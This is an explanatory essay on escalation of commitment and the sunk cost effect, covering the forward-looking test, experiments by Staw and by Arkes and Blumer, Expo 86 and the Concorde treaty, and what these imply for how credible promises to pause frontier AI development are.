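# Escalation of commitment in state technology programs and what it implies for pausing AI

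## Sunk costs, escalation and believable promises to stop

Escalation of commitment means continuing a course of action, or putting more into it, after evidence that it is failing. People do this with bad jobs and unhappy relationships, but the best-known cases are state technology programs. The mistake is popularly called the "Concorde fallacy", after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together. Governments also stop such programs, sometimes early and sometimes after spending billions, and a later government occasionally revives one.

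That record is relevant to artificial intelligence because proposals to pause or halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) ask companies or states to stop something expensive in which many people have a stake. These proposals often rely on a promise made well in advance. How believable that promise is depends partly on why organizations continue projects they might be expected to drop.

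Scholars often define escalation as a mistake. Drummond (2015), in *Knee deep in the big muddy*, defines it as persistence beyond an economically defensible point, and Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe people who carry on when objective evidence suggests that doing so is unwise. A neutral definition is more useful for case histories because people usually disagree about whether the persistence was a mistake.

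A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising spending, tells British civil servants that sunk costs "should not affect decisions about what to do next". *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023), a circular from OMB, the White House budget office, covered decisions to stop programs as well as to start them, and said past costs "should typically not count". So ignorance of the rule is probably not the main reason governments persist.

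### The forward-looking test

The rule is to compare only the future costs and benefits of continuing with those of stopping. Suppose a program has cost $8 billion so far, needs another $4 billion, and will be worth $5 billion when finished. Finishing is right, because the remaining $4 billion buys something worth $5 billion. The program as a whole would still lose $7 billion, having cost $12 billion in all, but stopping now would lose $8 billion. The $7 billion figure doesn't help anyone choose between finishing and stopping, but an auditor needs it to judge whether the program should ever have begun, and OMB let analysts count past costs for that sort of overall assessment.

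Now suppose the finished program will be worth only $3 billion. Finishing would lose a further $1 billion, so the government should stop unless the closing costs are more than $1 billion. Closing costs are what the government must pay because a program stops, such as contract penalties, damages or cleanup.

| Value when finished | Closing cost | Result of finishing from here | Result of stopping | Better choice |
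|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | none | gain of $1 billion | zero | finish |
| $3 billion | none | loss of $1 billion | zero | stop |
| $3 billion | $1.5 billion | loss of $1 billion | loss of $1.5 billion | finish |

In general, let V be the value of the finished program, C the cost still to come, K the cost of closing, and S the value of the program's resources in their next best use. Finishing is right when V − C is greater than S − K, and the $8 billion does not enter the comparison. S is easy to forget, but HM Treasury tells appraisers to include it because resources already paid for could be sold or put to another use. If a buyer would pay $1.5 billion for the half-built plant, stopping is better than finishing even when the finished program would be worth $5 billion.

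Closing costs can also differ for the department and the country. HM Treasury classes penalties as transfers, which move money from one party to another and don't in themselves make society as a whole better or worse off. If a government would owe $1.5 billion in penalties to its own country's contractors, stopping the $3 billion program would be better for the country even though finishing it would be better for the department's budget. Cleanup is a cost to the country as well, because it uses up labor and materials.

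Past spending does change the answer in one legitimate way, by reducing the cost that remains. The program worth $5 billion would have failed the test on its first day, when the whole $12 billion lay ahead, but it passes once more than $7 billion has been spent and less than $5 billion remains. A sponsor who can get the program that far has a sound argument for finishing it, however poor the original idea was. Some sponsors understand this. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that by the time of the protests "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but it can be sound if what remains to be built costs less than the finished plant is worth.

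Stopping a program may also rule out resuming it later. The restart cost is the expense of resuming a stopped program, including rebuilding its teams and supplier network. Drummond describes construction firms that mothballed half-built apartment blocks after the 2008 financial crisis and waited for prices to recover. She recommends this approach where outright abandonment would be very expensive to reverse. In the worked example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the finished program would be worth $8 billion in a few years. If the government can resume it for the original $4 billion, that chance is worth about $1 billion today, before upkeep and interest. If the engineers have left and resuming costs an extra $4 billion, the chance is worth nothing. Officials who fear a high restart cost therefore have a respectable reason not to stop at all.

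### Error, interest and sound calculation

In the earlier example, the government finishes the $3 billion program even though it has no closing cost, no resale value and no prospect of recovery. One explanation is psychological error, in which the people in charge can't bear to see the $8 billion go to waste. Arkes and Blumer call this the sunk cost effect and trace it, with experimental support, to a desire not to appear wasteful. A closely related explanation is self-justification, or persisting to show oneself or others that one's earlier decision was right.

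The philosopher Ryan Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives a test for the error. People are honoring a sunk cost if they choose to go on but, with everything else the same, would have chosen otherwise had they spent nothing. Here, the test is whether the government would pay $4 billion to finish the program if it had received it two-thirds built as a gift. Because the remaining cost must stay the same, refusing to start again from nothing for $12 billion would not show the error. Similarly, in Doody's illustration, someone who holds a $100 opera ticket and still wants to go is not committing the fallacy merely because she would refuse to pay $1,000 at the door.

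Political interest is different, because the people it moves may be reasoning perfectly well. Spending another $3 billion to finish the program loses $1 billion, or $10 for each of a hundred million taxpayers, but the minister who cancels it has to announce that the $8 billion already spent bought nothing. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors by governments are of this kind, because a sunk cost for a nation is not a sunk cost for the coalition of politicians and officials who keep the program alive. Explaining the fallacy to them would change little, because they have correctly weighed their own gains and losses.

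The remaining possibility is that continuing is the better choice because stopping is expensive. Drummond mentions Accenture, the consulting firm, which faced possible penalties of about £1 billion when it left a project to build electronic records for Britain's health service. The usual test in escalation research, whether the cost of completing a project exceeds its benefits, leaves out such penalties. Bowen and Radzicki (1991) make this criticism in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, using the case of Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver.

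The fair began as a $78 million plan. By January 1985 its official operating budget was $802 million, with a projected deficit of $311 million. The management scholars Jerry Ross and Barry Staw treated it as a prototype of escalation. Bowen and Radzicki reply that by the summer of 1985 the cost of stopping may have outweighed everything else, so that a sensible official would have continued. Their argument is right in principle, but their "costs if stopped" add money already spent and benefits forgone to the closing costs. A reader has to remove those two items before applying the forward-looking test to the figure.

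Expo 86 also shows why outsiders struggle to tell the explanations apart. In April 1984 the fair's chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling unless the building unions quickly accepted a settlement. He estimated that closing would mean a write-off of about $80 million plus some lawsuits, while continuing would cost about $950 million. The write-off was largely money already spent, so the cost of closing was the lawsuits, for which he gave no figure. Bill Bennett, the premier of British Columbia, later said of the decision to build that "your loss could be just as great by not proceeding". That could be the sunk cost fallacy, or it could be a fair summary of contracts signed and damages owed. Bennett had also fought two elections while responsible for the fair, which gave him a political reason to see it open.

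Public arguments are weak evidence of motive. A politician who wants a project for its jobs may talk about waste because voters dislike waste. When Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion already spent would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer open their paper with this textbook sunk-cost argument, but they concede in a footnote that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives. They observe only that the senators apparently found this argument more compelling than others they might have offered.

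The paperwork can mislead too. Bowen and Radzicki suggest that self-justification changes what decision-makers expect a project to cost and bring in, especially where the benefits are hard to measure. An official who is emotionally attached to the $3 billion program can satisfy the test just by believing that the program will be worth $4.1 billion, and the file will then show a sound calculation. Bennett said he had neither the time nor the competence to estimate the fair's benefits, and he said "You can't put a price on that" about the lift it gave to the province's confidence.

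Observers can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that people who consider past spending are committing a fallacy. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to sunk costs is often rational because of the information they provide, concerns about reputation, or limits on money and time. On the first of these, an article from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics center, argues that a firm that has poured resources into a fruitless project would be foolish to ignore that fact. Considering past spending can therefore favor quitting. If engineers once promised the whole program for $8 billion, their new estimate of $4 billion to finish it deserves suspicion. If finishing would actually cost $6 billion, the program, worth $5 billion, should stop.

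An outsider would need the estimates of remaining cost and value as they stood at the time, the contract terms, and some idea of who stood to lose from a cancellation. Historians can sometimes get this information decades later, but people watching a live program usually can't.

### Why a promise to stop may fail

Suppose that at the outset the government had promised to cancel the program if its expected value ever fell below its full cost. A condition like this, set in advance to force a review, a pause or a cancellation, is called a trigger. The promise is sensible when the government makes it, because contractors who expect to lose the work if the trigger is met have a reason to give honest estimates. After $8 billion has been spent, the program is expected to be worth $5 billion against a full cost of $12 billion, so the trigger is met. But finishing would cost only another $4 billion,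 for a gain of $1 billion, so a minister who applies the forward-looking test will break the promise. The contractors could work this out from the start, so the promise never gave them a reason to estimate honestly.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic statement of the problem, gives the example of a government that would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. The government could say that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build the houses and the army engineers then build the levees.

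Nobody in the example is shortsighted or dishonest, and Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymakers take the entire future into account. But nothing makes later officials consider how expectations about their choice shaped what other people did earlier. This is a problem for the standard advice to ignore sunk costs. An official who has learned to disregard the past will disregard old promises along with old spending, unless breaking a promise would have bad consequences in the future.

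A promise to stop becomes a credible commitment when breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it, because others then have reason to believe it. In the worked example, the government must stand to lose more than $1 billion by going on. That loss might come from a forfeit or from damage to its standing with every future contractor. Kydland and Prescott's remedy for the flood plain is a law against building there, so that there are no houses the government would be tempted to protect. But legislatures can repeal laws, and concern for reputation can make stopping harder. Doody argues that people honor sunk costs partly to protect their standing as reliable partners, and a government may likewise finish a bad program to look steadfast.

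### Starting a stop and keeping it

In AI, such a promise is usually an if-then commitment, in which a developer or state agrees to take a stated safety step, such as pausing, if a trigger is met. Whether they will stop when the trigger is met and whether the stop will last are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the other.

A pause in AI is in one respect harder to start than the stop in the example. The $3 billion program meets its trigger because it has become disappointing. An AI safety trigger is likely to be met because a model has become powerful, which may be when it is worth most to its owner. If the finished model would bring its developer $20 billion and only $4 billion remains to be paid, keeping the promise means giving up $16 billion, while much of the danger falls on other people. By the forward-looking test, continuing can then be worthwhile for the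 developer but not for society.

A government that stops a program has to decide again at each budget and after each change of leadership whether to keep it stopped, and later leaders may have made no promise to do so. A high restart cost makes officials reluctant to stop, but once they have stopped, it also makes them less likely to resume. People propose both pauses and halts for AI. A pause has an expected end or a condition for resuming, and a halt has neither. Those who agree to a pause will want to keep their teams and equipment ready, which lowers the restart cost and so makes the pause easier both to accept and to end early.

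## What experiments show about sunk costs and personal responsibility

Outsiders couldn't tell which of several reasons kept Expo 86 going. In an experiment, a researcher can keep future costs and benefits the same for everyone and change only how much was already spent or who spent it. If people then choose differently, the past must be affecting their choices. But most participants are students making decisions for imaginary companies.

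Some of these experiments vary who was responsible for the original decision, and others vary how much money has already been spent. The difference matters to governments because a new minister who takes over a program isn't responsible for the decision to start it, but the money has still been spent.

### Responsibility for a failed choice

The management scholar Barry Staw published the founding experiment on escalation of commitment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a fictitious company with falling profits. The case begins in 1967, when the company has an extra $10 million for research, all of which must go to either the consumer products division or the industrial products division. The students read ten years of sales and earnings figures before choosing. The case then jumps to 1972, when the executive has another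 $20 million to split between the divisions in any proportion.

Half the students made the 1967 choice themselves, and the other half read that an earlier executive had made it. Within each half, some learned that the chosen division had since recovered while the other division had declined, and the rest learned the reverse.

Students who had made the choice and seen it fail put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, back into the same division. Those who had made the choice and seen it succeed put back 46.0%, or about $9 million. Students who had inherited the choice gave the division less than $10 million on average, whether it had done well or badly. Staw's explanation was that the students who had picked the failing division gave it the most money to justify themselves, since a recovery would prove their original choice right.

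This result doesn't show that the students were wrong. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, point out that the case didn't include the expected returns needed for an economically sound decision, and that a student could justify investing in either division. The students may also have invested in the division they believed in. Someone who chose consumer products presumably thought it was the better division, and five bad years may not have changed her mind, whereas someone who inherited the choice may never have believed in it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-Based Escalation*, argue from two experiments that such preferences can explain the responsibility effect. But a preference alone doesn't explain why students gave their division more after bad results than after good ones, unless they also thought a struggling division needed the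 money more.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this gap between bad and good results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which participants make the first choice and see it fail, and found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 participants put 46% of the money back into their first choice, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

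Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and replaced the research funding with spending on advertising or product design. All their participants made the first choice themselves. Some saw five years of results and others only five quarters, to test whether people persisted because they thought an investment needed more time.

| Second investment, and who made it | Share to original choice after bad results | Share after good results |
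|---|---|---|
| Research (Staw's students) | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, after five years (MBA students) | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, after five years (undergraduates) | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, after five quarters (undergraduates) | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, after five years (New Zealand undergraduates) | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, after five quarters (New Zealand undergraduates) | 58.1% | 54.2% |
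| Product design, after five years (New Zealand undergraduates) | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, after five quarters (New Zealand undergraduates) | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, the difference was in the opposite direction from Staw's finding, and in the other two it was small enough to be due to chance. On average, participants reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Some of the groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but an effect as large as Staw's should have appeared in at least one comparison.

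More recent replications have not fully reproduced the original result. Białek and colleagues (*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising project. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan the researchers registered before collecting data, reports partial support for Staw.

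*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), combined decades of escalation research. It found that people escalate more when they were responsible for the initial decision, when they have invested more in the project, and when it is closer to completion. Such averages can be too high if researchers tend not to publish null results. The responsibility effect is probably real in some settings, but it's much less dependable than its place in management textbooks suggests.

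### Money already spent

The evidence on sunk costs is stronger. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish. A separate group read about the same rival, but their company had spent nothing, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to develop a radar-evading plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

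The two groups faced much the same choice under the forward-looking test, because each would pay about $1 million for an inferior plane. A plane that is 90% built could be a safer bet than an employee's suggestion, but the difference in expected success seems too small to explain why 85% would spend the money on the part-built plane and 17% on the new one. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average answers were 41% for the part-built plane and 34% for the new one.

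Arkes and Blumer also tested whether the effect depends on personal involvement, by rewriting the story to be about "Acme Airlines" instead of the reader's own company. The share willing to finish the part-built plane fell from 85% to 64%, which they treat as weak support for a role for involvement. But the share willing to start the new plane also fell, from 17% to 5%, so students were less willing to spend in general when the company wasn't theirs. The gap between the part-built and the new plane shrank only from 69 percentage points to 58, so most of the sunk cost effect remained when the money and the original decision belonged to somebody else. This suggests that a change of minister may not be enough to stop escalation.

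Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices. In this theory, people feel gains and losses relative to a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose, as a simplification, that the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions of dollars. A manager has lost $9 million and can spend another $7 million for a 40% chance of getting back all $16 million. This is a bad bet, because the $7 million returns only $6.4 million on average. If she stops, her pain is √9, or 3. If she continues, she has a 60% chance of a pain of √16, or 4, and a 40% chance of none, which averages 2.4, so she continues.

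Now suppose that someone who has lost nothing gets the same offer, and that the pleasure of a gain also follows the square root. A 40% chance of a $9 million profit gives him an average pleasure of 1.2, and a 60% chance of losing $7 million gives him an average pain of about 1.6, so he turns it down. Self-justification plays no part in this example. A successor would behave like the original manager if she thought of the $9 million as her own department's loss, but not if she counted gains and losses from the day she took office.

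Prospect theory doesn't explain why people find it so hard to write the money off. Arkes and Blumer suggest that they don't want to appear wasteful. In one of their studies, students imagined buying a frozen dinner for $3 and then an identical one for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. In another, students were less willing to buy a superb second-hand printing press if they had just bought a new press (53% said yes) than if they had just bought delivery trucks (77%). Wanting to avoid waste made these students less likely to spend, the opposite of the result with the plane. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports attempts to replicate three later studies by Arkes on the same theme, two of which succeeded.

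In their best-known study, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people buying season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay the normal price of $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. They then counted ticket stubs, leaving out six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

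Arkes and Blumer's experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences would not have passed the usual threshold for statistical significance if Arkes and Blumer had also counted deviations opposite to the direction they predicted. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one. In a much larger field experiment, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no sign that people who paid more used it more.

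Another of Arkes and Blumer's demonstrations is even weaker evidence of a sunk cost effect. Students imagined they had accidentally bought tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students they had won a free trip and could pick either one, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. Those students had no sunk cost, so many people may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

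Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of the effect overall. They separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The effect weakens over time for things already paid for, but the evidence that it does so for unfinished projects, such as state technology programs, is poor. In a 1977 study by Staw and Fox, participants made several investment decisions in a row and invested more in the third than in the second.

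The effects of past spending are also hard to separate from those of being nearly finished, because a project that has used up most of its budget is usually close to completion. When Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately, people responded mainly to how close the project was to completion and very little to how much it had cost. Officials near the end of a program may therefore be keener to finish it than its remaining costs and benefits justify, even if they've spent little. Roth and colleagues describe a treasure-hunting computer game in which most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging.

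Economics courses don't seem to reduce the sunk cost effect. When an economics professor gave the ski-trip question to a class that had recently covered sunk costs, about a third of the students chose the $100 trip, much the same as among psychology students who had never studied economics. Roth and colleagues likewise found no support for the idea that economic training reduces the effect. They found that the effect is particularly strong among students and young people, so experiments on students may overstate how strong it would be in a cabinet or a budget office.

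### Bankers and wartime leaders

Experience with a particular kind of decision may help more than general training. Garland and colleagues (1990) studied petroleum geologists deciding whether to continue exploring after drilling dry wells, and found no sunk cost effect. A dry well costs money, but a geologist also learns something from it about the next one. Few ministers get comparable practice, since most will decide whether to cancel a multibillion-dollar program no more than once.

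*Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, examined the role of responsibility using nine years of records from 132 California banks. When a borrower is in trouble, a bank can admit the problem by setting money aside for the loss and eventually writing off the loan, or it can keep hoping for repayment. After senior executives left, banks set more aside for losses and wrote off more bad loans. Turnover on the board of directors, whose members were further from the lending decisions, had no consistent effect of this kind.

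The pattern is what self-justification predicts, but new executives have another reason to write off loans quickly. Investors will blame the losses on the people who left, and the bank's later results will look better by comparison. The motive matters for predicting what happens next, though it may not matter much to someone who just wants the bank to face its losses. An executive who is only clearing out a predecessor's mistakes will be as slow as anyone to admit her own.

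The political scientist Sarah Croco found a similar pattern among leaders at war. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), she used data on wars between states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. She classed a leader as culpable if he had been in power when the war began or had political ties to the leader who was. People at home tended to punish culpable leaders, but not others, for losing. Culpable leaders therefore had more reason than others to hold out for a good result instead of settling.

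Her explanation relies on political interest and doesn't require psychological error. It also implies that replacing a prime minister with a colleague from the same party changes little, since the colleague inherits the blame. Some caution is needed because countries don't change leaders at random. Voters tired of a war may elect someone who promised to end it, and that leader would probably have settled anyway. The same problem would affect any study of whether new governments cancel old programs.

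### Ambiguity and reputation

Many critics say that researchers in this field confuse persistence with error. Bowen argued in 1987, before his work on Expo 86, that people in escalation experiments face a dilemma with unclear evidence, and that carrying on for a while is a reasonable response. This is a good criticism of Staw's experiment if the claim is that responsible students invested too much. Staw's defenders can partly answer it by pointing to random assignment. All the students who got bad results saw equally ambiguous figures, so ambiguity alone can't explain why those who had made the choice invested more than those who had inherited it. The plane experiment is less open to the criticism, because participants read a story in which the rival's product is plainly better.

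Persisting may also improve how other people see a decision maker. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) used a story much like Arkes and Blumer's, in which a chief executive either finishes the inferior product or cuts the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who finished it as more honest and more caring. They rated her as only slightly more competent, and that difference could be due to chance.

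Dorison and colleagues then tested whether people would act on this opinion when money was at stake. Participants learned what another person had supposedly chosen in the same story, and could send that person any part of a small bonus. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient would decide how much to return. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had stopped. This greater trust was somewhat justified, because in another experiment people who had chosen to persist returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who had chosen to stop.

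So a decision that loses money on a project can still earn the decision-maker some trust. But people were no more likely to persist when others could see their choice, as they should have been if they were weighing this benefit each time. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalized how others would judge them and persist out of habit, even in private. On that view, the benefit to reputation explains why the habit exists, but an official who secretly persists with a hopeless program is still making a mistake.

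The executive in the story had never named conditions under which she would stop. Dorison and colleagues expected persistence to look honest partly because it is consistent with a person's earlier choices and words. Someone who had announced a stopping point beforehand might therefore lose less trust by stopping, and might even lose trust by going on, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Helping people stop

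The remedy that follows most directly from Staw's work is to hand the decision to someone new. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this with employees of a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. It's unclear how long the benefit lasts, since a successor who decides to continue then has her own decision to defend. In *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two experiments, and the first gave no evidence that the effect is stable over time.

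Officials may also ask a language model, which has no career to protect. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. After making the first choice and seeing it fail, the model gave the failing division an average of only $4.65 million of the $20 million, about a third of what Staw's students gave. As an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division, but it also endorsed only 13% of plans to move the money out, so it wasn't consistently applying the forward-looking test. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. The model also gave the failing division 69% of the money on average when told to play an executive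 who had championed that division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college. The stock options made this partly a matter of self-interest, but an official who wants a detached opinion would still do well not to mention her own stake in the program when she asks the model.

Other remedies leave the same person in charge. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several and found three that reduced commitment to a losing choice. One was making failure less threatening to the decision-maker. Another was judging people by how carefully they decided, whatever the outcome. The third was setting a minimum target in advance and agreeing that missing it would mean a change of policy, which is close to what the previous section called a trigger.

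A plan made in advance can reduce escalation even if it doesn't specify what to decide. Doerflinger et al. (2017) asked participants to form an "implementation intention", a plan to do a particular thing when a particular situation arises. In this case, participants planned to stop and deliberate at a critical point. In three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two based on poker, people with such a plan were less likely to stick to a failing course. An agency could easily do something similar by scheduling a review for when a program misses a milestone, though the review could still end in a decision to continue.

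Firm limits can also make people stop too early. Chip Heath's *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) found that people who have a budget for something tend to quit once they've spent it, even when spending more would be worthwhile. This is a mistake by the forward-looking test, but it would make a promise to stop more likely to hold. If Heath is right, many people would have kept to the limit where the minister broke the promise to cancel. But Heath's participants didn't have contractors urging them to raise the limit, or the power to rewrite the budget themselves.

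## Concorde: why Britain and France kept going

In November 1962, Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would carry about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. They expected development to cost £150–170 million and hoped to sell at least 150 aircraft. British ministers could change the project's budget, and they announced seven increases in the estimated development cost between 1964 and 1973. By the end of 1973, the estimate was £1,065 million. The two countries eventually built 16 production aircraft and gave 14 of them, in effect free, to their own state airlines.

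### A treaty with no exit

Britain first wanted to build the aircraft with the United States. In *Concorde*, Owen (2002) shows from Cabinet papers that ministers paid for design work in 1960 to gain a bargaining position with the Americans, who preferred a faster steel aircraft and kept putting them off. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) argues that the American refusal and Britain's 1961 decision to apply to join the Common Market then weakened Britain's position and pushed it toward France.

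The Treasury opposed the project from the start. In June 1961, 17 months before Britain and France signed the treaty, the chancellor, Selwyn Lloyd, suggested announcing that the project would be abandoned. In 1962 Henry Brooke, the Treasury's second minister, told a Cabinet committee that he didn't think the aircraft was commercially viable, and that he was worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline that flew Britain's long-haul routes, would put any of their own money into it. The committee was sure that supersonic travel would come, but felt that the proposal couldn't be justified on normal economic grounds. It thought that "substantially less than 170" aircraft might be sold. Less than three weeks later the aviation minister, Julian Amery, gave the Cabinet a figure of at least 150–170, and the Cabinet approved the project. The economic case for Concorde was therefore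 weak from the start, and ministers knew this when they signed the treaty.

The agreement's scope grew as officials drafted it. In July 1962 it covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and the version ministers signed on November 29 covered producing one as well. The final text, the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has seven short articles. The two countries would share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, and a committee of officials would supervise. The treaty has no cost ceiling, no end date and no procedure for leaving.

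Tony Benn, later the minister responsible for Concorde in two Labour governments, recalled that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister in 1962, had so little confidence in the French that he insisted on a "no-cancellation" clause. The treaty contains no such clause, but it bound the two countries because no article allowed either to withdraw, so withdrawing would be a breach. According to Hansard (1964), the official record of parliamentary debates, Roy Jenkins, then aviation minister, confirmed that the agreement provided for no indemnities if a government ended it.

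### Labour tries to leave

The Conservatives, who had signed the treaty, were also the first to consider withdrawing from it. By June 1964 the estimated cost had risen to £275 million. In a secret note now held by The National Archives, an official advised the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, that "the rational course would probably be to drop the Concord". But the official didn't think this was politically feasible, because the French were determined to continue and the aircraft had become a symbol of modernization in Britain. He didn't cite the money already spent as a reason to continue. He expected the two countries to have spent at most £30–50 million by the end of the year, and he thought Britain could write off its half. The next day the Cabinet agreed that, for political reasons, it couldn't withdraw. It postponed a further review until later in the year, but the Conservatives lost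 an election before then.

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 facing a large balance-of-payments deficit. It bore no responsibility for Concorde, and within ten days it published a statement promising to cut "prestige projects" and to re-examine Concorde urgently. Roy Jenkins, the Minister of Aviation, later told a seminar, whose proceedings Owen edited, that he had learned of the plan on his third day as minister from a whisper in the hall of his club. Three senior ministers had made the decision in a few days, with one dissenting, and without a fresh study of the costs. Jenkins doubted that the aircraft would ever pay, but he thought it foolish to present the French with a decision without first discussing it with them. He asked the Cabinet to think again, but it refused. His senior official, Sir Richard Way, later described the government's methods as "a text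 book example of how not to do it".

The law was a bigger obstacle to cancelling Concorde than French anger. *A treaty too far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) describes how the British government found that its agreement with France had the full force of an international treaty, rather than being a commercial contract. A country that withdrew might face heavy financial penalties, so on this argument cancelling was likely to cost even more than continuing. The agreement's legal status should not have surprised the government, since the text had been on public sale since January 1963.

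Leaving could have left Britain worse off than staying. Suppose France had finished the aircraft alone and a court had ordered Britain to pay the half it had promised. Britain would have paid about £140 million, the same as if it had stayed, but would have had no aircraft and no work for its factories. The money would also have left the country, unlike penalties owed to British contractors. If France had given up as well, its claim would presumably have been much smaller, perhaps only what it had already spent. Nobody could say which would happen, because no court ever considered the question.

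In November Jenkins gave his colleagues five options. They could break the treaty and accept the "political odium", persuade the French to settle for a £3 million research program, build only two prototypes, bring in Germany and Italy, or propose a three-way project to the Americans. None went ahead. In January 1965 he told the House of Commons that the government still doubted the project's economics but would stand by its treaty obligations (Hansard, 1965).

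### Nine years of reviews

Ministers gave Parliament the estimates below in answers printed in Hansard (1967, 1969, 1973, 1974). They cover both countries' development costs but not production costs.

| Date | Estimate | At 1962 prices, where given | British prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million | Macmillan (Conservative) |
| July 1964 | £275–280 million | £250 million | Douglas-Home (Conservative) |
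| March 1967 | £500 million | | Wilson (Labour) |
| May 1969 | £730 million | £480 million | Wilson (Labour) |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million | Edward Heath (Conservative) |
| May 1971 | £885 million | | Edward Heath (Conservative) |
| May 1972 | £970 million | | Edward Heath (Conservative) |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million | Edward Heath (Conservative) |

Concorde's estimated cost rose more than sixfold in cash terms, but between three and four times after adjusting for inflation. Benn attributed the real increase partly to design changes and partly to underestimating the work. The estimate also rose because Concorde's engine came from the TSR.2, a British strike aircraft. When the government cancelled that aircraft in April 1965, Concorde had to bear the whole cost of developing the engine.

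Some popular comparisons overstate how much Concorde's cost grew. *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), a post on a British government history blog, compares a final cost of over £1.3 billion with an original estimate of £70 million. The £70 million appears to be Britain's half alone, since a December 1962 report quoted in The Engineer's *This week in 1962* put the cost to Britain at £75–80 million.

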